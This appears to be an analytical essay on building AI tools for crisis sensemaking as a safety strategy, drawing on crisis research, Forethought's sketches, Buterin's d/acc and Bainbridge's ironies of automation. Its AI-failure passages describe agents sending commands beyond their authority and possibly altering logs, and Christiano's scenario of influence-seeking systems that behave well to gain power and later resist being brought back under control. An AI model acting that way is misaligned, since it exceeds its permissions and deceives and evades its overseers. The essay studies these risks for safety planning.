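# Building AI tools for understanding and coordination in crises as a safety strategy

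## Crisis-sensemaking tools and the failure they are meant to prevent

A crisis-sensemaking tool is an AI system that helps an institution, such as a ministry, a grid operator or an alliance of states, work out what is happening in a fast crisis, what may follow, and how to act with others. Some researchers and funders argue that developers should build such tools before more dangerous AI capabilities arrive, so that people can keep pace with events that AI may accelerate. Critics reply that an institution that relies on AI to understand a crisis becomes more dependent on the technology it has to oversee, and may trust misleading advice without anyone noticing. Others think that tools matter less than who may give which orders and what governments and companies have agreed before the crisis starts.

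The idea draws on decades of research into how organisations misread disasters, and on a more recent worry in AI safety that a society run largely by automated systems could lose many of them at once.

### Why crises are hard to read

Sensemaking means forming a shared account of events from partial and conflicting reports while decisions are coming due. In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin and 't Hart (2007) define a crisis by threat, uncertainty and urgency. Something a community depends on is in danger, and leaders have to decide before they have essential information about causes and consequences.

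Waiting for the information does not always help. Weick argued in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988) that people find out what a situation is partly by acting on it, and that their actions change the situation. For example, if an operator facing confusing dials opens a valve to see what happens, the readings then reflect both the original fault and the open valve. Doing nothing avoids this complication, but it leaves the operator as confused as before.

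Weick's main case was the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Managers had committed to keeping quiet about the production of a toxic gas, partly to avoid alarm, and workers came to take this secrecy for granted. Staff switched the warning siren off after five minutes and did not restart it until gas had been escaping for 90 minutes. The plant had also cut its operating crew from twelve people per shift to six, leaving fewer people walking around who might have heard the tank rumbling. Authority tends to move upwards in a crisis, away from those who know the equipment. Workers said the shift superintendent, an administrator, arrived in a panic and asked them what to do. Weick relied on other people's accounts of the disaster and acknowledged that his emphasis on human action might border on exaggeration. He explained how sensemaking can fail but did not measure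 how often it does.

Speed makes all this worse because it leaves less time to learn from each action. Overload does too, because stress narrows what people notice on a display just when the number of signals is rising. A field crew and a minister also need different information about the same event, so one shared screen rarely serves both.

Divided authority is easiest to see in exercises by the research organisation RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game in which players acted as senior US national security officials. They faced a massive cyberattack, and nobody could identify the attacker. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for no known reason. The players' preferred responses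 depended on whom they blamed, and the response to China was incompatible with the response to terrorists or to a rogue AI. They noted that the government would need information from the private owners of the affected networks. They also wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and thought that the United States had not prepared one.

The game's designers chose the week's delay, so it does not show how long a real investigation would take. The more useful result is that the players could not decide on a response without deciding on a cause. Governments elsewhere have begun similar exercises. In those described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis.

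### An invented example

In a fictional case, the power fails one winter morning in three regions of a mid-sized country. Within six hours, the energy ministry has three accounts of the cause. The grid operator blames a faulty software update, a telecoms firm reports an intrusion from abroad, and a video spreading online shows a burning substation.

At hour 20, a cloud provider calls to report that AI agents working for a domestic logistics company are sending commands to outside systems they have no legitimate reason to control, including the controllers at two substations. The company thinks a customer's instructions went wrong. The provider suspects that someone has hijacked the agents. Nobody can tell whether the agents caused the power cuts, are reacting to them, or are clumsily trying to fix them.

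The ministry can legally order a shutdown of the data centres that host the agents. Those data centres also run hospital scheduling and part of the grid's load balancing. At hour 72 the hospitals' generators begin to run out of fuel, so the minister has to decide before then. A shutdown may end an attack, if this is one, or prolong the blackout.

### How the tools would work

In its *Design sketches* series (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three tools that the ministry could use. Other instalments cover fact-checking and coordination. The group calls all the designs early sketches in the series overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, and expects the real technologies to look different in some cases. Parts of several tools already exist.

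Forecasting on request starts from a question in ordinary language, such as "How bad will this get?" No one could score an answer to that, so the tool first generates several precise versions, for example whether more than a tenth of households in the northern region will lack power at noon on day four. For each version, a model tuned for forecasting looks up similar past events (a reference class), searches for current information, which may include the ministry's private data, and returns a probability. The tool then puts the results into plain language and explains where the precise question may miss what the user had in mind.

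The probabilities are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. Of all the events that a tool puts at 70 per cent, about seven in ten should occur. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, but adds that their calibration is inconsistent and that they often fail to recognise questions unlike anything in their training. This is a problem for the ministry because, although there have been many blackouts, almost none have involved AI agents at the controls. Developers can improve a forecasting tool by scoring it on questions that have since resolved, or by testing models whose training data stop at some past date on later events. However, the forecasts for this crisis can be scored only after the minister has made the decision.

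To compare a shutdown with another day of waiting, the ministry would simulate both options. The user describes the situation and the action being considered. The tool identifies the main actors (here the grid operator, the cloud provider and perhaps a neighbouring government), and language models choose each actor's moves, as players do in a role-playing game. Another model acts as game master, deciding what results from the moves and advancing the clock. The tool runs the game hundreds of times, then reports how often each outcome occurred and at which points a small change altered the result. The user can then try other interventions.

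Those frequencies are easy to misread. If the blackout spreads in 30 per cent of 500 runs, the sampling error is only about two percentage points, but that figure measures how much the result would vary if the runs were repeated, not how accurate the simulation is. If the game master's estimate of how fast the agents can copy themselves is too low, all 500 runs will contain the same error. Forethought acknowledges that bias in the game master would distort everything after it, and expects validation to take longer than in forecasting because the feedback is slower and noisier. The group still sees value in a tool that makes people consider more possibilities than they otherwise would, which has been the main purpose of human scenario planning.

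The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has built a related but much more limited system. Its *Red Kraken* describes an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan in which members of Congress played the US government and a custom AI agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations, played Beijing. The agent simulated one adversary in a game with human players, whereas the platform in the sketch is fully automated.

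Forecasts and scenarios both need an account of the present. Automated analysis of open sources, or open-source intelligence (OSINT), would supply part of it. The tool keeps a database of facts and earlier inferences about organisations and people. When a report comes in, an analysis engine relates it to the database and infers motives and hidden facts, and a summariser picks out the points that matter. For the telecoms firm's claim of a foreign intrusion, the tool might offer three possible explanations with the evidence for each.

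Language models already summarise and generate hypotheses reasonably well. Picking the right hypothesis is much harder, and Forethought warns of false confidence. It also concedes that the most valuable cases are often those where information is most hidden. In the invented blackout, the decisive evidence is a set of command logs on the cloud provider's machines, and public material can't replace them.

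Collective fact-checking addresses claims like the one about the burning substation. On the social network X, users write "community notes" that correct or add context to a post, and X shows a note once readers across the political spectrum have found it helpful. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) report that bots have begun to write these notes, which need the same approval from human readers. The larger design would cover the whole internet, with AI systems writing the notes and a classifier predicting whether readers would approve them, so that a note could appear before readers voted. Forethought estimates the cost at very roughly one to ten cents per post.

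The classifier is faster, but it predicts what readers will find helpful, and in the first hours of a blackout readers do not know what happened either. Provenance tracing, from the same set of sketches, may suit the ministry better. It breaks documents into single claims, follows each claim back through its citations to the original evidence, and looks for circular sourcing. A trace might show that the substation video is four years old, or that three agencies reporting a foreign attack all got the claim from the same telecoms engineer.

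The remaining tools help institutions act together. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* begins with fast facilitation, in which an AI system holds short private conversations with 3 to 300 people and maps where they agree and disagree. The system then proposes a statement or next step and revises it in response to complaints. The Habermas Machine, an experimental 2024 system, did a version of this, and facilitation services such as Chord already operate.

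In automated negotiation, each party briefs an AI delegate, and the delegates bargain through a neutral mediator that can hear private information without passing it on. Impossibility theorems imply that a party will sometimes gain by misrepresenting its position to the mediator, unless the designers give up many worthwhile deals. Forethought also states that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not possible today. Research on parts of the problem continues. For example, Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project on whether AI agents that do not trust one another can design, negotiate and keep to their own contracts.

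Verification aids would help the ministry get answers from the cloud provider, which may not want to open its customers' records to the state. Under the design for confidential monitoring, both sides hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions, such as whether the agents have stopped sending commands. The auditor examines all the provider's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers to both sides, says how confident it is that nobody restricted or distorted its view, and deletes the data. Forethought considers this technically difficult because the useful versions need very high reliability. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data could eventually reduce the need to trust the auditor, but ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme document from a UK government research agency, calls such methods "not practical yet for many applications".

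People can also misuse all these tools. Forethought says companies could use confidential coordination to collude, and others could use it to plan coups. Forethought also says it has not yet worked out which versions are safest to speed up.

### The failure that many systems share

In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described a failure worse than a badly handled blackout, one from which a society might not recover at all.

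He argues that machine learning does better at goals that people can score quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, than at goals they cannot score, such as helping that person judge whether the candidate deserves the vote. In his account, as institutions hand over more of their work, the scores keep rising but reflect less and less of what they were meant to measure, and people gradually lose the ability to notice.

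Some systems may also come to pursue influence, through selection rather than malice. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that aims at influence will score well because good performance leads people to give it a larger role. From the outside, it looks like a system that is simply doing its job. Christiano's examples include a system that gives reasonable policy advice so that more people will consult it, which is uncomfortably close to a crisis adviser. By catching small failures as they occur, engineers may also remove the medium-sized ones that would have served as a warning.

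Reliance on AI systems grows until people could no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once for the same reason. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack occurs. A few systems face conditions unlike their training and malfunction. Their failures worsen the crisis, which exposes more systems to unfamiliar conditions, and frightened people make mistakes too. Systems that had behaved well to gain influence now have less reason to do so, because their position after the collapse matters more than the approval of institutions that may not survive it.

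A shared weakness and a shock are enough to cause the cascade. The pursuit of influence matters afterwards, when people try to take back control from systems that can resist them. Christiano was describing the form that failure would most likely take, but he explained in the discussion below the essay that his median expectation was for people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

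One reader in that discussion questioned the motive, arguing that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose, so they should want to police one another and make catastrophes less likely. As a comparison, the reader said that the world could probably not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, yet nobody expects this because the leaders have no way to coordinate it.

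Another reader replied that causing a catastrophe might become a faster or surer way for AI systems to gain influence than working within the rules, especially if they could foresee people uniting to take their influence back. People might also voluntarily give the systems more power to deal with the catastrophe. The reader also disputed that coordination was necessary, because in China's warlord era many military commanders seized power for themselves at around the same time without any strong pact. On this view, leaders today don't attempt coups because they would gain little from them.

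The objector then narrowed the dispute to whether a group of systems could cause a catastrophe and profit from it while other systems opposed them. That seemed difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Neither side had evidence to settle the question. The objector later reread the scenario and trusted it less because it does not specify what would make a shock impossible to recover from.

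The remark about handing over power describes what this literature calls emergency delegation, which means giving decisions to AI systems because a crisis leaves people too little time to make them. This can happen without any AI scheming, and armed forces are already discussing it. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the US Army and executives from 14 technology companies worked through a 2027 war scenario in which AI-driven attacks adapted faster than human defenders could respond. Afterward, Army officials were considering a sliding scale of acceptable risk, with more autonomy for defensive AI agents in wartime than in peacetime. The event was a seminar, and no such policy exists yet. But the officials' reasoning is the same as in the reply, and they are not careless about control.

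An AI tool that helped people understand an attack faster would weaken the case for delegating decisions to AI. But if officials obeyed the tool because they had no time to check it, they would still be delegating those decisions.

### What the ministry has to oversee

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. In the hypothetical blackout, the ministry has to oversee the crisis, the AI agents involved in it, and the tool that advises the ministry. Overseeing one of these well does not ensure that the ministry oversees the others well.

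The crisis affects power, fuel and patients. Engineers can read meters at a substation, and the ministry can send repair crews or ration electricity. But the ministry could restore power everywhere without learning what the agents were doing. To find that out, it needs to know what commands they sent, what instructions started them and which accounts they can use. The cloud provider and the logistics company hold all of this information. They can also revoke the agents' access to outside systems, which might make the larger shutdown unnecessary.

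Officials using the advising tool need to know which reports went into an answer, how well the tool has done on similar questions, and whether a separate source agrees. Some of this checking has to happen before the crisis. Forethought proposes public tests in which, for example, an evaluator gives the model two cases that are identical except for the organisations named, and checks whether its judgement favours its own developer. Such a test would matter here if the same company had built both the adviser and the agents.

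Suppose that at hour 60 the tool estimates an 80 per cent chance that the agents caused the blackout, and recommends the shutdown. Even if the tool has a good record on power cuts, it may have based this estimate on logs that the agents had altered. It may also run in one of the data centres on the shutdown list, in which case the order to stop the agents would leave the ministry without the tool's advice for the last twelve hours.

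## The case for building these tools ahead of other AI

Ordinary progress in AI may eventually produce most of the ministry's tools, so a funder needs a reason to pay for them now. Advocates think a society copes better with a dangerous technology when the means of handling it arrive first, and that people can often influence which of the two comes first even when they can't stop either.

### Changing the order of technologies

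The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development, though many later writers say "technology" instead of "technological". In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that an imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that a single breach of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. People can still affect how fast technologies develop, however, and possibly the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

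Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early, partly because it "could advise us on policy". He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that developing it before nanotechnology would reduce the risks of nanotechnology, while the opposite order would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. Today's proposal also uses AI for advice, but it would build limited AI advisers before the most dangerous systems.

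In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews attempts to control technology and finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. A 1995 protocol prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. In the same decade, US export controls on encryption largely failed because code is easy to copy. None of the bans he reviews was fully effective. But the order in which technologies arrive is often an accident. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas.

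That example shows that the order of inventions can matter enormously, but nobody in the fifteenth century knew which invention to hurry. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) argue in *Differential technology development* that the approach requires people to be able to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible, and take low-emission energy as their model. They also divide risk-reducing technologies into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. Crisis-sensemaking tools are closest to the defensive kind, because they leave the dangerous technology as it is and help an institution respond to it. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), changed the name of the approach but kept both conditions.

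### Forethought's argument

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, applies this reasoning to AI applications. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Some AI applications reduce existential risk.
2. People can make these applications arrive earlier than they otherwise would.
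3. While AI is advancing quickly, a small change in timing can put a protective capability ahead of the dangerous capability it is meant to counter.
4. One developer or funder can speed up an application without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous capability often takes a consensus.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conclude that many more people who work on existential risk should build such applications, or prepare institutions to use them.

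The essay considers applications meant to help people see what is coming, agree on a response, or deal with a particular danger, for instance by automating AI safety research. Crisis-sensemaking tools serve the first two purposes. The essay explains how each application might help but doesn't measure whether any does. Good forecasting scores, for example, don't show that a minister makes better decisions with a forecasting tool.

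It may also be hard to tell in advance which technologies reduce risk. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts thought that the shield, though it looks purely defensive, would make a first strike more likely because the country that had it would be safe from retaliation. Similarly, a crisis simulator that helps the energy ministry predict how a neighbouring government will react to a shutdown could also help that government, or an attacker, predict what the ministry will do. Nielsen also points out that differential technological development assumes that more technology will solve the problems technology causes, which moves power towards people with technical skills.

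He advises having independent people regularly reassess each line of work, rather than concluding that the category is useless. "Crisis tools" are hard to defend as a single class because some are easier to misuse than others. A tool that traces a video's origin and shows that it is four years old is hard to misuse, while a confidential negotiation system could help a cartel as much as an alliance.

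Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think work to speed up the most fashionable or profitable applications may bring them forward by only weeks or a few months. For applications that are hard to imagine or pay poorly, they think it could be many months or even years. They do not expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades. They suggest four ways to speed up development.

One is data, including ways to score performance. Developers could collect examples of serious mistakes and use them to train tools that help people avoid them. For the ministry, this might be a record of past emergencies showing what officials knew at each hour, what they believed and where they went wrong. With an automatic score, a system can practise without waiting for a person to judge it, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. Public benchmarks also help, because developers compete to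 do well on them. But the handling of a blackout can't be scored as clearly as a game of Go, so practice will probably improve crisis judgement more slowly than skill in games or programming.

Developers can also improve the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that controls when it searches, which steps it follows and how it checks its work. The next model may make this software unnecessary, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it can still be worth writing if the temporary improvement comes at a critical time, or if it produces data that later systems can use.

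The allocation of computing power will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. If a company can run thousands of automated researchers, whether it has them improve a treaty-monitoring system or an advertising system may determine which is ready first. Advocates would therefore try to persuade company leaders and governments in advance to reserve computing power for protective applications.

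The remaining approach has little to do with AI. People can build better interfaces, earn a reputation for reliability, add privacy protections, and prepare institutions to adopt a tool quickly. This seems the most promising of the four approaches for crisis tools, because a ministry that has never agreed with the cloud provider on access to command logs will gain little from a better model, even if it arrives early.

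Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that speeding technology up is easier than slowing it down, because a breakthrough needs only one successful team, whereas a developer who holds back may leave the market to someone else. It adds that almost everyone can support beneficial tools, while efforts to delay technology create opponents. This is convincing for building the tools, but acting alone is not enough to put them to use. Two governments have to agree before they can negotiate through a neutral system, and a ministry has to let a tool into its control room. Being able to build without a consensus also means that someone who wrongly judges a harmful tool to be beneficial can build it.

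Forethought suggests that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential-risk field should make building these tools a focus now, and that more than half could reasonably be working on related projects by the time the applications matter a great deal. It argues that the area is underexplored, that it could direct large amounts of automated work, and that many people can contribute in parallel without competing for a few positions of political influence. These reasons support moving more people into the area, but they do not show that the share should be 30% rather than, say, 10%. The essay presents the figure as a judgement and gives no calculation for it.

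### What four months could be worth

To assess the ordering argument with invented numbers, suppose that one serious crisis will occur in the next 24 months and is equally likely to fall in any of them. A useful tool would be ready at the start of month 12 without a special effort, or at the start of month 8 with one. The effort makes a difference only if the crisis comes in months 8 to 11, which has a probability of 4/24, or about 17 per cent.

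Suppose also that the institution in charge has a 30 per cent chance of handling the crisis disastrously without the tool and a 20 per cent chance with it. The value of the speed-up is:

4/24 × (30% − 20%) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The overall chance of disaster falls from about 24.6 per cent to 22.9 per cent. For a national or global catastrophe, that reduction would be a very large benefit from the work of a few teams.

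The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the crisis has only an even chance of happening in those two years, the benefit halves. If the ministry will not approve any such tool before month 12, the benefit disappears. And if the tool misleads officials and raises the chance of disaster from 30 to 35 per cent, having it four months earlier increases the overall chance of disaster by about 0.8 percentage points.

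Spreading the risk evenly over two years also obscures what Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mean by reversing an order. Suppose the crisis is certain to come in month 10, when some dangerous capability becomes available. Moving the tool from month 12 to month 8 puts it ahead of that capability and gives the full 10-point benefit, while moving it from month 8 to month 4 adds nothing for this crisis because the tool would already have been ready in time. In practice nobody knows the month, so the expected benefit is an average over many possible dates. Speeding up the tool helps most when much of the danger falls between the earliest date it could be ready and the date it would have arrived anyway.

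AI capabilities can also change considerably in a few months. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimates that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, a tool using four-month-old models would manage tasks only about two-thirds as long as one using the newest models. But the report also considers it plausible that progress will slow or level off before 2030, in which case a lead of a few months would matter much less.

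### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a similar programme because of a different worry about power. He set it out in "My techno-optimism", a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023), and restates and extends it in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to central authorities.

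Buterin argues that the two aims support each other. When attack is easy, people live under constant threat of catastrophe, and whoever offers protection can take charge permanently. Easy defence lets small, free communities survive without such a protector. He therefore rejects decentralised technology that ignores the balance between attack and defence. He also rejects safety through central control, because the central authority is often a source of risk itself. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

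Forethought describes its agenda as Buterin's d/acc, specialised to AI and focused on existential security. But the two differ over who should control the tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would gladly persuade governments and AI companies to direct computing power towards useful applications, while Buterin would ask what happens when the government or company is wrong or abuses its position.

He prefers information tools that no editor or minister controls. He praises Community Notes, the reader-approved corrections on X, and favours prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price roughly estimates the event's probability. In an imagined pandemic in 2042, a market price implies a 60 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases. Most people take no action at first and rely on the air filtering already in place. A more cautious person with an immune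 condition has an AI assistant on their own device that recommends the safest places to go, based on air readings from thousands of participants.

Decentralised tools suit a pandemic better than the ministry's blackout. In a pandemic, thousands of people can each test the air around them and together produce data that no single office has, but the command logs that would explain the blackout are on one company's machines. A market price might combine people's guesses about the logs, but it would reflect only guesses unless someone with access traded on what the logs contain. Decentralised tools would be more useful to the ministry as a check on its own adviser. If a public market and the official tool disagreed sharply about the cause, officials would have a reason to look again.

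Buterin also takes seriously an objection that applies to Forethought's strategy. Critics in AI safety told him that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to rely on good technologies alone, and governments must slow the bad ones too. His answer begins with legal liability for harm, including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. In the hypothetical blackout, this liability would give the grid operator a strong reason to secure its substation controllers beforehand.

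Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if he became convinced that liability was too weak. Industrial AI chips could, for instance, stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. He regards both measures as temporary, since what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years, and would use the time to build defensive technology. Forethought also accepts slowing risky AI as part of the portfolio, but considers it less promising and less neglected than speeding up useful applications. Buterin's position is more persuasive on very short timelines, because a tool that needs two years of trials and procurement can't be ready if risky AI is one year away.

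### Norms that may last

Another reason to start early is to shape the habits that form around the tools. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Finnveden considers what will happen as AI systems produce new knowledge of their own. He wants societies to adopt good practices for this while the systems are still new. For example, people should be able to see how an AI investigation reached its result, and institutions with different political loyalties should each be able to check whether its methods are trustworthy.

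Finnveden gives several reasons why early practices might persist. People who reason badly also find it hard to recognise better methods, so poor understanding can perpetuate itself. Investment may follow whichever use of AI comes first, so that companies put their effort into engineering and neglect forecasting and strategy. People may also accept a method more readily before they know whom it will contradict. For example, a grid operator and a telecoms firm could agree before a blackout to use an AI system to reconstruct what happened, when each can still expect the findings to support it. If the system has already traced a blackout to the operator's software update, the operator is more likely to object to the method.

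Finnveden considers these arguments plausible but less solid than his case that AI will greatly affect what people believe. Sandberg gives them some support from the history of technology, in which the first product can set standards, attract the most users and shape later regulation. But bad practices can persist for the same reasons. If ministries start by accepting probabilities without explanations, suppliers may design their tools around that. Bengio and colleagues describe the wider problem that governments can entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Path dependence is therefore a reason to care about the first tools and the rules for using them, but only sometimes a reason to release them sooner.

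### Whether the tools would arrive anyway

Forethought takes seriously the objection that companies would build these tools anyway. If a company would have built the same tool by month 9, philanthropists who had it ready in month 8 gained one month, worth about 0.4 percentage points in the earlier calculation. Outside funding may also displace work that a company would otherwise have paid for, leaving progress almost unchanged.

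Proponents reply that markets take time to respond, perhaps a year or two, and neglect some applications altogether. Funders can look for the neglected applications, and can also build an early version of a tool to show companies there is demand.

The market objection should change which crisis tools advocates build, but it doesn't refute their case. Businesses already want forecasts, summaries and automated research, so a general forecasting model is a poor choice for charitable money. But few customers will pay for a blackout simulator they hope never to use, or for an auditor that a government and a cloud provider both trust. Many of the people such tools protect would never be customers. Buterin adds that removing central control also removes many of the usual ways to make money, which is why he spends much of his essay on methods of funding public goods.

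### Whether early work will last

Later AI systems might rebuild an early tool in an afternoon, or make it unnecessary. Finnveden expects much of the work that improves AI forecasting in the short run to stop mattering after a couple of years. He cites the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods able to use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. He also advises against projects that large companies have strong incentives to do better, such as making AI agents more capable in general.

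Some of this work could improve as computing power grows. For example, developers could have AI systems write forecasting questions and later check the answers, producing far more practice material than people could. Testing a model on events later than its training data is difficult because the model may look up an old news article that has since been updated to reveal the outcome. Developers have to decide before a large training run begins whether to give the model its data in chronological order, so the smaller trials need to come early. Experiments on which AI arguments lead people towards the truth are also urgent, because people already know what happened in the past year, whereas researchers can withhold that data from a new model.

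Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry less about permanence. They would accept a brief advantage at a crucial time, and they recommend aiming at the near future, where it is easier to predict which systems people will use. That is reasonable for a crisis in the next two years, but somebody has to keep rebuilding the tool, and a funder who pays for one version and leaves may achieve very little. The objection applies least to data agreements, staff who have practised with the tools, and records of past mistakes, because these should outlast several models.

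### Whether the work speeds up AI in general

Some people object to accelerating any AI application because it may bring dangerous AI closer. Forethought replies that applications such as negotiation tools are far from the core of AI research. Such tools could still speed up AI progress by attracting investment, or slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI projects. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the net effect to be very small. They accept that the effect could be larger for other applications, since methods for automating research in one field may help to automate it in another. In those cases they would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against society having less time to prepare.

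Suppose, as in the earlier example, that getting a tool sooner lowers the chance of disaster by 1.7 percentage points, and that each extra month before dangerous AI arrives lowers it by half a point because governments can prepare in ordinary ways. The tool would still be worth hurrying if the work brought dangerous AI forward by one month, but at four months the lost preparation would add two points of risk and outweigh the benefit. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt estimate neither quantity, and people who disagree about the value of a month's delay will reach different answers even if they agree about the tool.

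Finnveden gives some reason to think that AI could improve at understanding crises without improving as much at building technology. Building technology usually involves quick feedback and precise models, whereas understanding a political crisis requires messy evidence from many fields and some correction for bias. Work on understanding may therefore do less for engineering. He acknowledges exceptions, and suspects, though he is not confident, that favouring understanding over building is good.

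One of his own recommendations weakens the reply. He wants advocates to show governments and leading AI companies how good AI advice could become, so that they invest in it early. An impressive demonstration might persuade them to invest in all kinds of AI. The reply is therefore stronger for modest work, such as provenance tracing, better interfaces and facilitation between institutions, than for a powerful general forecaster built inside a leading AI company, where colleagues could also use it to plan their next model.

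## The case that the tools deepen dependence on AI

The objection that crisis-sensemaking tools deepen dependence on AI is more serious if the tools work well, because institutions then have good reasons to rely on them and to stop paying for alternatives.

### How a ministry could come to depend on its adviser

Suppose the energy ministry in the fictional blackout bought its tool five years before the power failed. At that time, duty officers phoned the grid operator, the telecoms firms and the regional offices every morning and wrote a report for the minister. The tool's briefing arrived sooner and was usually better, so the minister began reading that instead. When two duty officers retired, the ministry did not replace them, and nobody kept the list of phone numbers up to date.

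Then the power fails, and the tool attributes the failure to the AI agents and recommends the shutdown. Officials would have to go back to the original reports to check this, but few of the remaining staff have ever done that, and the officials have a dozen other decisions to make. The minister signs the order, so a person has formally made the decision, but the tool's account of events left only one sensible choice.

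By this point the ministry depends on the tool, even though nobody has acted foolishly, because it can't do the task acceptably without the tool or check how the tool did it. Forethought itself expects something like the start of this process. It thinks good enough forecasting systems might outperform any unaided person, making it "almost mandatory" to consult them.

The rest of the chain draws on one argument about operators in industrial plants and another about whole societies. Applying either to a ministry's crisis room requires some extrapolation.

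### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, observed in *Ironies of Automation* that when engineers automate an industrial process or an aircraft's controls, they leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder.

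Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be skilled at running it. Knowledge suffers too. People can quickly recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need a current picture of the process. In plants run by hand, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one. An operator who suddenly has to take over must act on very little information, usually when something unusual has happened and the job demands more skill than normal. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

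Monitoring the computer is also hard, because people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Even an attentive operator can't check certain decisions as the computer makes them, because engineers installed it to make those decisions faster or better than the operator could. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the engineers considered inadequate.

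Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" has a short passage on computers that give advice, which is the part closest to crisis tools. Bainbridge argues that people following advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking the problem through. She also wonders whether operators would learn less from a display so clear that they could take it in without thinking. A one-page briefing that saves officials from comparing reports may likewise keep them from learning how such reports go wrong.

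Extending the rest of her argument to a ministry works only in part. Some of the faults she discussed develop within seconds, whereas 72 hours might be enough for experienced officials to question the tool's account, but the ministry no longer has those officials. Her argument therefore supports the claim about lost skills better than the claim about lost time.

National blackouts are also rare, so officials get little practice at handling them even without a tool. Their practice comes from everyday work, such as noticing which sources exaggerate and knowing whom to phone. A tool that writes the daily briefing takes this practice away. If the ministry used the tool only in emergencies, staff would keep their skills but would be new to the tool when they needed it.

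Bainbridge's paper is a short review of other people's studies, whose findings do not all agree. In one study, operators let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. The chain implies the opposite for a crisis, so experiments are needed to test whether officials under pressure defer to a machine.

She suggested keeping operators in practice rather than ending automation, by having them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or train on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general strategies. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a system that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. If a person has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace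 that the person can follow, even if others are more efficient.

All this costs money, and Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. But a finance department is likely to question why the ministry needs expensive drills for a tool that hasn't failed in five years.

### Gradual disempowerment

Bainbridge explains how a single organisation can lose control of a machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives reasons why many organisations might let this happen at the same time.

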